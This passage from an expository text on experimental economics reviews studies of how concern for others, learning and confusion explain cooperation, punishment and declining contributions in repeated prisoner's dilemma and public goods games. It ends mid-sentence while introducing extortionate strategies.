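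## Comparing and regrouping people by their concern for others

A researcher can also leave the repeated game unchanged and compare the participants. She measures each participant's concern for others in a one-shot task, where cooperating can't bring later benefits. She then checks whether those who showed more concern cooperate more in the repeated game.

### Whether generous people cooperate more

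*Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) analysed how 278 people, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave her partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the session. The computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, so about 23% of rounds would contain a defection even if both players always meant to cooperate. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

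The lowest ratio, 1.5, is also the ratio in the running game, where cooperating costs 10 and gives the partner 15. Without errors, a δ of 7/8 would be well above the selfish threshold of 0.67. Errors make cooperation harder to sustain, because players who punish every defection will soon punish an accidental one, and players who overlook defections invite exploitation. At a ratio of 1.5, the only equilibrium was for both players to defect in every round. The three higher ratios also had equilibria in which players began by cooperating.

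After the matches, 240 of the participants played a dictator game, in which each decided alone how to divide $6 between themselves and a stranger. The stranger would take part in a later experiment and receive nothing else. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

At the ratio of 1.5, people who gave something had cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often in their last four matches than people who gave nothing. At the higher ratios, the difference was only about 4 points and could easily have been due to chance. At 1.5, people who gave nothing were also more likely than givers to follow a strategy of defecting in every round. At the higher ratios they were, if anything, less likely to do so, perhaps because they saw that cooperating earned them more.

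Generosity thus seems to matter mainly where defecting is in a player's self-interest. But the result at 1.5 comes from only 72 people in three sessions. It holds for cooperation over all rounds, which also depends on how partners behaved. For first-round cooperation, which depends only on the player's own strategy, it appears only after adjusting for traits such as age and gender. The difference between the 16 points and the 4 points is also not statistically significant without that adjustment.

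### Which preferences fit the strategies people used

Dreber and colleagues also examined whether concern for others predicts people's strategies better than self-interest does. They calculated what each of 11 strategies would earn against the mix of strategies that participants used, then recalculated each strategy's value to an inequity-averse player (α = 2, β = 0.6) who compares the two players' total earnings over the match. The table shows some of the results at the ratio of 4.

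| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Money earned | Value to an inequity-averse player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 | 9.8 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 20% | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 | 19.9 |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 28.1 | −6.5 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 0% | 28.8 | 20.9 |

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, earned the most money of all 11 strategies and was the most common cooperative one. An inequity-averse player would prefer suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies the partner, because she strongly dislikes being exploited while she waits for a second defection. Almost nobody played suspicious tit-for-tat. At the ratio of 1.5, constant defection was best for both selfish and inequity-averse players, so inequity aversion can't explain why some people cooperated there. Comparing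 payoffs round by round changed which strategies were best but barely improved the fit.

Altruism explained people's choices better at the lowest ratio. For someone who put a weight of w = 0.22 on the partner's payoff, the common cooperative and uncooperative strategies were about equally attractive there, and people used both. But at the ratio of 4, the same person would do best by always cooperating or by punishing only after three defections in a row, and few people did either.

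Self-interest does not easily explain why 23% of players at the ratio of 4 always defected, since this strategy earned the least. Dreber and colleagues suspect that these players misjudged others. Someone who always defects has little chance to learn how her partners would respond to cooperation, especially when errors obscure their intentions. Dreber and colleagues also tested only simple models of concern for others, and they acknowledge that they cannot reject models based on intentions.

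They also asked participants to rate four reasons for cooperating on a seven-point scale, for each possible outcome of the previous round. The reasons were earning the most points in the long run, helping the partner, doing the morally right thing and not upsetting the partner. Between 69% and 88% of participants rated long-run points above each of the other reasons. People who gave more weight to long-run points also cooperated more at every stage of the analysis, but people who gave more weight to not upsetting their partners also cooperated more over all rounds. These ratings are only supporting evidence because people may not know their own motives well, as the participants in Crockett and colleagues' punishment experiment showed.

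### Charity, trustworthiness and guilt

*Individual characteristics and behavior in repeated games* (Davis, Ivanov and Korenok, 2015) tested a wider range of traits and found few clear relationships. Students first played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated pricing game in which two sellers each chose one of three prices. In both games δ was 0.93, high enough for selfish players to cooperate. A week later, 87 of them returned and decided how much of $20 to give to a children's charity, and whether to return half of $48 to a partner who had trusted them with money.

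To guard against chance findings, Davis and colleagues looked for effects that went in the same direction in both repeated games. Trustworthiness had no such effect. Generosity had one, but contrary to their expectations, players who donated more were less likely to switch to cooperation after exploiting a cooperator in the first round. This effect was no longer significant under a stricter correction for the large number of tests. The two partners' generosity and trustworthiness also did not predict how often both cooperated. Pairs with more men reached mutual cooperation more often, and pairs with more patient players may have done so too.

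The clearest correlation comes from a larger experiment by Bland and colleagues, with 770 participants. Before the repeated game, participants chose repeatedly between keeping 20 points for themselves and sharing a sum equally with someone else. The researchers estimated each person's β, the strength of their dislike of being ahead, from the point at which they switched between the two options. They excluded about a quarter of participants from this analysis for giving inconsistent answers.

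At δ = 0.1, where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, first-round cooperation was about 7 percentage points higher among players whose β was 0.5 higher. At δ = 0.8, where selfish players could sustain it, the estimated difference was about 5 points over all ten matches and 8 points over the last five. Only the 8-point estimate was statistically significant, and only weakly. Dislike of being behind did not predict cooperation at either δ. Bland and colleagues suggest that their measure of this dislike partly captured a wish to punish unfair offers, which has no role when the rules create the inequality.

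Correlations like these can't show that concern causes cooperation, because people who care more may also expect others to cooperate more. A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret, because one donation is a noisy measure of a person's concern, and noise usually pulls the estimated relationship towards zero. A more basic problem is that both conditional cooperators and selfish players adjust to the people they meet, which can hide a difference in their concern for others.

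### Sorting players into groups

Kölle and colleagues tried to overcome this problem by controlling who played with whom in experiments with 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn. They classified the 44% who would return cooperation in the single prisoner's dilemma described earlier as prosocial and the other 56% as selfish. They then formed groups, usually of ten, that were entirely prosocial, entirely selfish or mixed. Participants played 20 repeated matches, each with a randomly chosen partner from their own group.

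In the main experiment, δ was 0.6, too low for selfish players to sustain cooperation, and participants knew how everyone in their group had answered. In a second version, they knew nothing about their group. In a third, they knew its composition, and δ was 0.8. The table gives average first-round cooperation rates. The last column gives the midpoint between the rates of the prosocial and selfish groups.

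| Version | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, composition known | 72% | 35% | 18% | 45% |
| δ = 0.6, composition unknown | 68% | 46% | 22% | 45% |
| δ = 0.8, composition known | 85% | 67% | 40% | 62.5% |

The 72% is much higher than in earlier experiments in which cooperation was not an equilibrium for selfish players. In nine such studies, first-round cooperation in the seventh match ranged from 2% to 42%. Kölle and colleagues estimated that most members of the prosocial groups in the main experiment cooperated conditionally, with 40% playing tit-for-tat and 20% grim trigger, while only 9% cooperated unconditionally. When they extended the experiment to 40 matches, prosocial groups still cooperated in 61% of first rounds in the second half, compared with 22% in selfish groups.

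Telling people their group's composition could itself have raised cooperation, by giving prosocial players a sense of shared identity or a reason to expect cooperation. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gap, which was 54 points when people knew the composition and still 46 points in the second version, when they did not.

At δ = 0.8, selfish players also have a reason to cooperate, and the cooperation rate in selfish groups rose from 18% to 40%. The rise in prosocial groups, from 72% to 85%, was smaller and not statistically significant, although they had less room to increase. *How the shadow of the future might promote cooperation* similarly predicts that expecting repeated interaction matters more to individualistic people than to prosocial ones, and reports evidence that fits this prediction.

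The "selfish" groups can include people who care somewhat about others. The mild altruist from the earlier examples would be placed in one, yet she can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.6, so some of the cooperation in these groups may come from concern for others. Some cooperation in the prosocial groups may have been strategic, since a player who would return cooperation even in a single game can also cooperate in the first round to encourage her partner. The experiment shows that people's answers in the single game matter for cooperation in the repeated one, but it doesn't identify the reason for any particular move.

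### How the effect of concern depends on other players

In *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, Kartal and Müller (2018) model players who differ in their taste for cooperation and do not know each other's tastes. According to Kölle and colleagues' summary, in some equilibria players with a strong taste for cooperation follow strategies such as grim trigger or tit-for-tat, while the others always defect. A group whose members have stronger tastes can sustain more cooperation, although everyone defecting remains an equilibrium.

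A simplified version for the running game shows why the group matters. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator makes a player feel as bad as losing k euros. In a single game she returns cooperation if k is at least 10. In the repeated game, if she expects a share p of the group to follow grim trigger and the rest always to defect, then at δ = 0.6 she prefers grim trigger when

p × (k − 2.5) ≥ (1 − p) × 10.

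The left-hand side is what she gains if she meets a cooperator, and the right-hand side is what she loses if she meets a defector. At δ = 0.8 the future is worth more, so k + 10 replaces k − 2.5. The table gives the smallest k for which she cooperates.

| Share of the group she expects to follow grim trigger | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 5.8 | 0 |
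| 90% | 3.6 | 0 |

At δ = 0.6, a player with k = 11, who would count as prosocial, defects if she expects only half the group to cooperate, while a player with k = 5, who would count as selfish, cooperates if she expects 90% to do so. Each additional cooperator makes cooperation worthwhile for people who care less about others, so a small difference in the make-up of two groups can produce a large difference in behaviour.

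Kölle and colleagues found some support for this in groups that contained both types and whose members had received no description of the group. Groups with a larger share of prosocial people cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.41 for first rounds and 0.46 for all rounds. With so few groups, neither correlation quite reached statistical significance.

The midpoints in the earlier table can also be used to check whether a group's composition affects cooperation. If prosocial and selfish people behaved the same way whoever was around them, a group with equal numbers of each would cooperate at about the midpoint. In the main experiment, mixed groups cooperated 10 points less than that. They began at an intermediate rate and later fell to about the level of the selfish groups, so their prosocial members must have become much less cooperative than people like them in prosocial groups. The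 gap between prosocial and selfish groups therefore combines the effect of a person's own type with the effect of the people she meets. When nobody knew the composition, mixed groups were at the midpoint, and at δ = 0.8 they were slightly above it. The effect of the people she meets may be small in those conditions, or opposite changes in the two types may have cancelled out in the average.

Kölle and colleagues calculate that separating people by their concern for others would have raised average cooperation from 35% to 45% in the main experiment, but would have brought no gain in the other two versions. They caution that the benefit depends on how long people interact and what they know about each other.

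### Why the studies seem to conflict

In games where selfish players cannot sustain cooperation, the results mostly agree that people with more concern for others cooperate more. Generosity predicted cooperation at Dreber and colleagues' lowest ratio, β predicted it at δ = 0.1 in Bland and colleagues' experiment, and prosocial groups cooperated far more than selfish ones at δ = 0.6. The results conflict for games where selfish players can sustain cooperation. Neither Dreber and colleagues nor Davis and colleagues found much sign that concern mattered in these games, but Kölle and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between prosocial and selfish groups.

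Mixing players can hide the effect of concern in such games, or even reverse it. The fair-minded player from the earlier examples (α = 1.2, β = 0.5) dislikes being exploited so much that, at δ = 0.8, she cooperates only if she is at least 64% sure that her partner follows grim trigger. A selfish player needs to be only 50% sure. If both think the chance is 60%, the selfish player cooperates and the fair-minded one defects. But the fair-minded player would cooperate in a group where she expected nearly everyone else to. A study of randomly matched players could therefore find no correlation between concern and cooperation, or a negative one, although concern would matter a great deal in a different group.

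But group composition can't explain all of the difference in cooperation. When Kölle and colleagues told players nothing about the groups, prosocial groups cooperated more in the first match, before anyone could have learned whom they were playing with. That difference must come from the players themselves, and a study of randomly matched players could in principle detect it.

The choice of measure may partly explain this. A dictator game tests whether people help a stranger who has done nothing for them, and many conditional cooperators may see no reason to. In Kölle and colleagues' single game, 40% of participants were conditional cooperators and only 4% cooperated whatever the other player did. A task that measures whether people return cooperation should therefore predict repeated play better than one that measures giving. But Davis and colleagues' test of trustworthiness, which measured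 how people respond to a generous partner, did not systematically predict repeated play.

The continuation probability may also matter. Kölle and colleagues' higher δ, 0.8, is exactly the threshold for cooperation by a selfish player who thinks their partner is as likely to cooperate as not, so a little concern for others, or a little more optimism, could be enough to make someone cooperate. Self-interest alone gave players a much stronger reason to cooperate in Dreber and colleagues' experiment at the ratio of 4, and in Davis and colleagues' games with δ = 0.93. If this explanation is right, the gap between prosocial and selfish groups should shrink as δ rises towards 1, but Kölle and colleagues tested nothing above 0.8.

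### What the sorting task measures

Kölle and colleagues sorted people using almost the same game they played afterwards, with the same moves and payoffs. This helps the measure predict repeated play, but anything besides concern for others that affects choices in both games also contributes to the prediction. A person who brings a habit of returning favours into the laboratory would count as prosocial and would probably cooperate in the repeated game, whether or not she cared about her partner.

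The task may also sort people by what they expect from their partners. Second movers reply to a known move, but those who would return cooperation may assume that others would too, which would make them more willing to cooperate in a first match. Kölle and colleagues measured personality, intelligence, attitudes to risk and respect for rules at the end of the session, but not expectations about partners.

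Sorting people by intelligence can also change how much they cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos compared groups with higher and lower intelligence and found that higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run. But intelligence is unlikely to explain the difference between prosocial and selfish groups, because the two types did almost equally well on a ten-question reasoning test, averaging 4.43 and 4.49 correct answers.

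The groups did differ in their respect for rules. Participants placed 50 balls in two urns, one of which paid twice as much per ball as the other. The instructions gave the rule as using the lower-paying urn, although following it helped nobody. Prosocial people put an average of 23.2 balls there, compared with 15.3 for selfish people. Some members of the prosocial groups may therefore have returned cooperation because they thought it was the rule. Their cooperation would still be intrinsic, but it would respond differently to a change in payoffs. If cooperating still cost 10 but gave the partner only 12 instead of 15, an altruist with w = 0.7 would stop cooperating in a single game, while a person who simply followed the rule would continue. Kölle and colleagues used only one set of payoffs, so their groups could have contained either kind of person.

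## Inferring the motive from the record of play

Sometimes the game is already over, so nobody can change the payoffs or sort the players. A competition authority may have only the prices that two firms charged, and a researcher reanalysing an old experiment may have only the moves. Both have to infer the players' motives from their actions.

### One record, three explanations

Suppose the running game had a continuation probability of 0.9 and happened to stop after four rounds. The player cooperated in round 1 but her partner defected, and both then defected in rounds 2 to 4.

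To explain her moves, a researcher has to assume what she cared about, what she expected of her partner, and how much she valued the next round compared with the current one. A patient player values the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one, because 0.9 is the chance of reaching it. A player who is impatient or doesn't think ahead values it less. The table describes three players who could have made these moves. Each believes her partner either follows grim trigger or always defects.

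| What she cares about | Value of the next round | Chance of grim trigger needed for her to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Her own money | 0.9 | 22% |
| Her own money and, a little, her partner's (w = 0.2) | 0.6 | 78% |
| Fairness (α = 1.2, β = 0.5) | 0 | 94% |

Each player cooperates in round 1 if she is at least this confident. When her partner defects, she concludes that he always will, so her best reply is to defect too.

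For the first two players, the condition for cooperating in round 1 is

p × [δ(15 − 10w) − (10 − 15w)]/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − p) × (10 − 15w),

where p is the chance she gives to grim trigger and δ now stands for the value she puts on the next round. As before, the left-hand side is her expected gain and the right-hand side her expected loss. This is one inequality with three unknowns, so many combinations of goals, beliefs and patience satisfy it. Economists call this an identification problem. More rounds with the same partner would not solve it, because all three players would simply go on defecting.

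### From moves to strategies

A more modest aim is to find out which strategies people followed. The researcher lists some candidates, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting. For each player, she calculates how likely the recorded moves would be under each strategy if the player made occasional mistakes. She then finds the strategy shares and the mistake rate that make the combined records of all the players most likely. The strategy shares from Dreber and colleagues and from Kölle and colleagues are estimates of this kind.

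With a 5% chance of a mistake in each round, the four moves above have a probability of about 81% under grim trigger and 4% under constant defection. Tit-for-tat also gives 81%, because it differs from grim trigger only after a partner who has defected cooperates again. Even if the researcher knew that the player followed grim trigger, all three explanations would remain possible, because all three players follow it.

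The estimates also depend on which strategies are on the list. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, avoided a list by grouping players by their behaviour. In their experiment, 188 people in Brussels played 100 rounds, either with one partner throughout or with a new one each round. The researchers grouped players first by how often each combination of moves had occurred, and then by how often the players cooperated after each combination. Within each group, they estimated the probability of cooperating after each combination and let it change during the game.

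Some of the resulting patterns resembled tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection. Others resembled win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats a move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Montero-Porras and colleagues concluded that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people still learning. But their first grouping depends partly on what a player's partners did, so two people with the same dispositions could end up in different groups.

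### From moves to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what a player was pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring it the most reward. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of how valuable each action is in each situation, and updates it after every round:

new Q = (1 − λ) × old Q + λ × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation).

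Here λ is the speed of learning and γ is the weight on later rewards. The inverse problem is to infer the unknown rewards from people's recorded actions. The researcher assumes that people learn roughly this way and searches for the rewards that would make those actions most likely.

Inferring rewards from the record of play doesn't remove the identification problem. A reward of zero for every action would make all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any record. The inferred rewards also depend on the discount factor γ that the researcher assumes. A person may contribute to a public good because she likes contributing, or because she wants money and expects her contribution to encourage others. A researcher who sets γ too low will mistake the second motive for the first.

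*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied this method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. The games lasted 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds, and players saw their groupmates' average contribution after each round. Earlier classifications left 18.5% to 32% of behaviour unexplained, often under labels such as "confused" or "other".

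Hausladen and colleagues first clustered players by the pattern of their own and their groupmates' contributions over time. Their method can match two players who make the same change in different rounds. It produced six clusters for the ten-round games. The last column of the table adds some motives that would fit each pattern.

| Group | Contributions | Motives or causes that would fit |
|---|---|---|
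| Free riders | Near zero throughout | Self-interest or spite |
| Switchers | Alternate between high and low | Experimentation, confusion or random choice |
| Threshold switchers | High, then a sudden and lasting drop in any round | Self-interest or conditional cooperation |
| Gradual decliners | High at first, with full defection mostly near the end | Reputation building, conditional cooperation or learning |
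| Unconditional cooperators | High even when others contribute little | Concern for others, principle or confusion |
| Consistent cooperators | High while others also contribute | Almost any of these |

They then estimated the rewards for each group, letting players switch between several sets of rewards, which they call intentions. Adding a second intention improved the fit most, so they used two, one cooperative and one defecting. Free riders and both kinds of steady cooperator mostly kept the same intention, while Switchers had roughly a 50% chance of changing theirs each round.

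Across all game lengths, Hausladen and colleagues classified 21.4% of participants as Switchers. The share was 41% in the seven-round games, 34% in the ten-round games, 10% in the 20-round games and zero in the 30-round games. They suggest that Switchers are trying out strategies before settling on one, and that partners should be patient with them because their defections often don't last. But Switchers' play is also consistent with random choice. Someone who tossed a coin each round would switch half the time too, and Switchers responded little to others' contributions, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players.

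To check the groups, Hausladen and colleagues repeated the sorting 100 times with a random 80% of the participants. The new groupings closely matched the original, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. They also report that individuals returned to their usual group in only 29.9% of repetitions, compared with 16.7% by chance. These results are hard to reconcile unless the numbering of the groups changed between repetitions. The groups explain only 29.5% of the variation in behaviour over time, and 26.9% of participants were closer to another group than to their own.

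These checks test how well the groups describe behaviour. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that similar contributions may come from different motives, and they suggest letting γ differ between groups in future work. While γ is the same for all groups, a difference in patience could look like a difference in what people want. "Cooperative intention" is therefore best read as a tendency to contribute, which may come from selfishness, kindness or a mistake.

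### Why contributions decline

Average contributions fall in most repeated public goods games, and why players gradually contribute less is an old question. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, argue that most people are willing to cooperate but want to contribute slightly less than others do.

In one experiment, 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the contributor. In one part, students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In the other part, they played ten rounds, with new groups each time, and stated what they expected the others to contribute.

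Fischbacher and Gächter used the tables to classify 55% of the students as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders. Another 12% raised their contributions with those of others up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no type. On average, a student contributed about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others contributed.

This rule is enough to make cooperation collapse. If everyone follows it and expects the others to repeat the previous round's average, an average contribution of 8 tokens falls to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8, and settles near 1.7, although nobody is a free rider. Real contributions fell more slowly because people adjusted their expectations gradually. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game using the students' own tables and the way they updated their beliefs, the simulated decline closely matched the real one. When they replaced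 the tables with a rule that each student contributes exactly what they expect others to contribute, there was no decline.

A researcher who saw only the contributions might conclude that selfishness had spread, since by the end most people behaved like free riders. The tables and stated beliefs suggest that their preferences had stayed the same. But the simulation would work equally well if people had misunderstood the game when they filled in the tables. Fischbacher and Gächter wrote that they could "safely assume that the participants understood the game", because everyone had answered ten control questions correctly.

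Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, dispute this. They argue that many people start out unsure how to earn the most and gradually learn from their own payoffs to contribute less. Learning should be harder when other people's contributions have a large effect on a player's earnings, because they obscure the cost of her own. If each contributed token returns m tokens to every one of N group members, Burton-Chellew and West measure her influence over her own payoff as

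(1 − m)/[(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

In Fischbacher and Gächter's game this is one third. It falls as the group or the return grows.

Burton-Chellew and West isolated learning from concern for others by having 216 people play a public goods game without telling them that other people were involved. Participants put virtual coins into a "black box" and saw what came out. When they had 43% influence over their own payoffs, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When they had 11% or 12% influence, contributions ended slightly above 50%. Contributions can therefore decline because people learn from their payoffs, even when nobody is disappointed in anyone else.

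Burton-Chellew and West then compared 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions began at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence. This comparison is less decisive than the black box, because influence also reflects how costly it is to help. Contributing a token costs the player 1 − m and gives the others m(N − 1) in total, so where influence is low, each token she gives up does more good and an altruist has more reason to keep contributing.

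Burton-Chellew and West tested several models of concern for others, including some in which people are more patient when contributions do more good, but none fitted the data as well as a learning model. Influence also mattered less in games that showed players their groupmates' payoffs. Learning explains this because players could see that low contributors earned more, whereas helping cost the same whether or not they saw those payoffs.

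In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, described earlier, 616 people played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among people who saw only their own payoffs than among people who saw only others' contributions. This is also evidence against attributing the decline to disappointed conditional cooperators, who should react at least as strongly when they see others' contributions directly.

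Some evidence suggests that learning is not the whole explanation. In half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, students filled in their tables after playing the ten rounds, and their tables did not differ significantly from those others had filled in beforehand. If the students had learned that contributing loses money, the later tables should have been less generous. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which contributions recovered when the game restarted. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) compared a standard game with one that gave players little information. They found that simple learning could not produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

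### People who cooperate with computers

In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) tested whether the contribution tables measure concern for others. They had 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that would contribute at random. They used Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and control questions, adapted as needed for the computers. Participants knew that their contributions to the computer group would affect only their own earnings.

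| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and contributed nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin think confusion is a likely cause, but acknowledge that cooperation may be an instinct or a social norm so ingrained that people follow it even with computers. In either case, the table doesn't directly measure concern for the other players.

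Concern for others may account for more than the difference of 0.8 tokens. A person may contribute to computers because she wrongly thinks that matching others earns her the most, and contribute to people both for this reason and because she cares about them. If she contributes the same amount to both, taking the difference would miss her concern.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training and found that they contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and that the mix of types also differed. They concluded that concern for others has a crucial role in play between people, and that social norms may be the main reason for contributing to computers.

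Strømland and colleagues criticised this study by Wang and colleagues because most participants in one of its experiments still answered a further question incorrectly. They suggest that some people may wrongly believe their choice can influence others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the study had no comparison group with less training, so it could not show that the training had reduced confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

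*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes a more direct test, in which researchers told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their contribution tables, their beliefs or their contributions in a repeated game. That is difficult to explain if people contribute only because they don't know how to earn more. The evidence suggests that both learning and conditional cooperation help explain the decline, but a record of contributions alone can't show how much each matters.

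### What would narrow the answer

Stated beliefs remove one of the unknowns. Suppose the player in the four-round match valued the next round at 0.6 and said she had given grim trigger a 50% chance. If the altruism model is right, her cooperation in round 1 implies a w of at least 1/3. If she had said 90%, the minimum would be only about 0.15.

Some records also include changes in payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation paid a player's partner 20 instead of 15. The selfish player would still need to be 22% sure that he would cooperate before cooperating herself. The mild altruist would need to be 61% sure instead of 78%, and the fair-minded player, as in the earlier example, would never cooperate. But the change also gives the partner more reason to cooperate, so a selfish player who expects this may cooperate more often too. The researcher therefore needs to know her beliefs before and after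 the change.

How a player treats partners who cannot benefit or cannot respond also helps reveal her motive. The next table adds a fourth player, who copies her partner out of habit or by mistake. The robot partner follows grim trigger, and the player knows this. The person in the last column has already cooperated and will have no later chance to reward or punish the player.

| Player | With the robot | With the person |
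|---|---|---|
| Selfish and patient | Cooperates | Defects |
| Mildly altruistic, less patient | Defects | Defects |
| Fair-minded, ignores later rounds | Defects | Cooperates |
| Copies her partner | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A selfish player who valued the next round at only 0.6 would also defect in both cases, but she would not have cooperated in round 1 of the original match.

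## Telling spite from punishment, bargaining pressure and rivalry

A player who gives up some of her own payoff to harm her partner may be punishing him to get him to cooperate later, or pressing for a larger share than he wants to give her. The rules may reward her for finishing ahead of him, or she may simply be spiteful. These explanations make different predictions about which changes to the game will stop the harm.

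| Explanation | What she wants | What should stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Later cooperation | A last round, or a partner who will never learn of the harm |
| Bargaining pressure | More than an equal share | A last round, or a partner who cannot change his moves |
| Reward for rank | A higher place than his | Payment by her own total alone |
| Spite | His loss | None of these changes |

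In the last round, players no longer have a reason to invest in future cooperation or to press for a larger share, so that round can't separate the two motives. A researcher can instead have the partner offer equal cooperation while many rounds remain. A player who is investing in cooperation accepts, but one who wants a larger share may hold out for more.

### When punishment pays for itself

Suppose that the two players in the running game have fallen into mutual defection, and that she can pay 2 to take 6 from him. As in the earlier example of costly punishment, each round of restored cooperation is worth 5 to her. A selfish player therefore gains from paying c when

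p × 5 × δ/(1 − δ) > c,

where p is the amount by which paying raises the chance of restoring cooperation for the rest of the match. At δ = 0.8, paying 2 is worthwhile if p is above 0.1. At δ = 0.2, she can expect only a quarter of a round more, worth 1.25. She then loses money by paying 2 even if punishment always works.

| δ | Value of restoring cooperation | p at which paying 2 breaks even | p at which paying 5 breaks even |
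|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |
| 0.5 | 5 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 4% | 11% |

These figures may overstate how worthwhile punishment is. If cooperation lasts only two rounds before breaking down again, the 10% at δ = 0.8 becomes 28%. If he is certain to retaliate by taking 6 from her, it becomes 40%. A selfish partner also has little reason to keep cooperating when δ is below 0.67, unless he fears further punishment.

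A player who pays at δ = 0.2 may have misunderstood the game, but if she understood it, she was not trying to secure this partner's future cooperation. She may have wanted revenge or a higher rank, or acted out of spite.

### Punishing strangers and cooperators

Experimenters can remove the investment motive by giving people new partners every time. A punisher then cannot benefit from any cooperation her punishment brings about, although the punished person's later partners might (Elster 2005). Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter called this "altruistic punishment" in 2002. In their public goods games, cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they could not. The threat alone had an immediate effect. People contributed on average close to 60% of what they had when punishment was possible, and slightly above 50% when it was not.

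Fehr and Gächter attributed punishment to negative emotions towards defectors. Elster calls the punishment altruistic "at least in its consequences", which leaves the motive open.

Defenders of self-interest reply that human psychology developed in repeated encounters and "misfires" when people meet only once, an argument Fehr and Henrich discuss in a paper on strong reciprocity. As with cooperation in games played once, this may explain where the anger came from, but an angry punisher is still not calculating a return.

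Anger at free riders doesn't explain why some people punish cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play a public goods game in groups of four. As in Fischbacher and Gächter's game, each member had 20 tokens, and every token contributed gave 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. After seeing the contributions, students could pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

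Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred in all 16 cities, but to very different degrees. In some cities, people punished these cooperators as harshly as free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. The option to punish raised contributions by a statistically detectable amount in only 11 cities.

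Because the groups stayed together, some of this punishment may have been an investment in higher contributions later. With five rounds left, a player who pays 1 token to punish breaks even if the target then contributes half a token more in each round. In most cities, people spent less on punishing cooperators who had contributed more, as one would expect if they wanted to raise contributions. But a target who already contributes all 20 tokens can't contribute more, so this motive can't explain punishing him.

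Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely explanation for the punishment of cooperators in most cities. Students who received more punishment in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. A selfish player might also retaliate to discourage further punishment. Retaliation in the tenth and final round would be better evidence of revenge, because there would be no later punishment to discourage.

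A player might also punish out of rivalry, since paying 1 to take 3 improves her position relative to her target by 2 tokens. It doesn't improve her position relative to the average of the other three members, because that average also falls by 1. Rivalry would therefore explain the punishment only if she cared about a particular rival. A researcher could test this by making each token spent remove only one token. Punishment would then leave the gap between the two players unchanged, so someone who cared only about the gap would have no reason to pay, but someone who wanted revenge might still do so.

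### Pressure for a larger share

A player can also withhold cooperation to get more than an equal share. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to do this systematically in a very long prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortionate strategy enforces

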